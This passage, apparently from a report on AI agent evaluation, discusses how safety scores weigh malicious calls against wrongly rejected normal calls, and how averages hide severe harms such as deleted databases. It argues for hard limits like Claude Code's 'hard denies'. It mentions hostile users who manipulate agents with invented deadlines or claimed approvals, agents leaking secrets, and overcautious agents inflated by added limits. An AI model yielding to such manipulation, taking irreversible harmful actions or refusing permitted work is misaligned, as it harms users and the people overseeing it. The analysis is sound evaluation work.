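with anything below zero counted as zero. Here ρ is described as the relative cost of accepting a malicious call. With ρ = 2, one percentage point of accepted malicious calls costs 2.5 points and one of rejected normal calls costs 1.5, so the actual ratio is about 1.7. The score does what it should at the extremes, because an agent that rejects everything gets zero, and so does one that accepts everything as long as ρ is at least 0.5. But it can't show which of those two agents a zero refers to.

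As with the cost of crashes, an average can hide the worst harms. Suppose nine of B's ten harms are misfiled documents, each with a loss of 2, and the tenth is a deleted database with a loss of 1,000. B's total loss is then 1,096, which is worse than doing nothing. If the tenth had also been a misfiled document, the total would have been 98. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) leaves safety out of its overall reliability score because an average can hide severe harms. Evaluators should therefore report harms by severity.

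They should also report how uncertain the counts are. Ten harms in 1,000 tasks are consistent with a true average of about 5 to 18, which puts B's loss between about 174 and 446 at the original weight of 20 per harm.

### The case for hard limits

With any finite penalty for harm, enough completed tasks can outweigh a harm, however bad. One alternative is to limit harm and compare completion only among agents that stay within the limit. Yang and colleagues do this by defining their goal as completing the largest share of authorised tasks while keeping the rate of unsafe actions at or below a chosen level ε. In the invented example, a limit of 1 percent excludes C, and B then beats A because it completes more tasks. A limit of zero leaves only A.

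A limit can instead apply to a kind of action. Claude Code's automated check is designed never to approve what Anthropic calls "hard denies", which include sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination. Users have to run such a command themselves or leave the automatic mode, but the agent can still do the rest of its work.

This suits irreversible harms, because a published password stays published however many tasks the agent completes afterwards. Irreversible actions also seem to be rare. Anthropic sampled nearly a million actions by agents using Claude and found that only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. Limiting only those actions would leave most of an agent's work unaffected, though some tasks depend on a single irreversible step, such as sending an email.

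Fixed limits are also harder to manipulate than penalties that an agent weighs against each other. The hostile users in *BLINDSPOT* invent deadlines or claim that a manager has already approved the request. Given a deadline, an agent that weighs penalties may conclude that waiting is worse than acting, but a rule that forbids the action outright still applies.

The argument against hard limits is that they can be wrong in unforeseen situations. A ban on sending data outside the company might stop an agent from sending error logs to a supplier's engineers during an outage. Anthropic accepts this in the constitution for its Claude models. The company values fixed rules because they make behaviour more predictable and easier to test, but it reserves "hard constraints" for a few especially high-stakes behaviours and otherwise relies on the models' judgement.

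That division seems right, as long as evaluators still count a task as undone when a limit blocks it. Otherwise a developer could keep raising the agent's safety score by adding limits until it did almost nothing.
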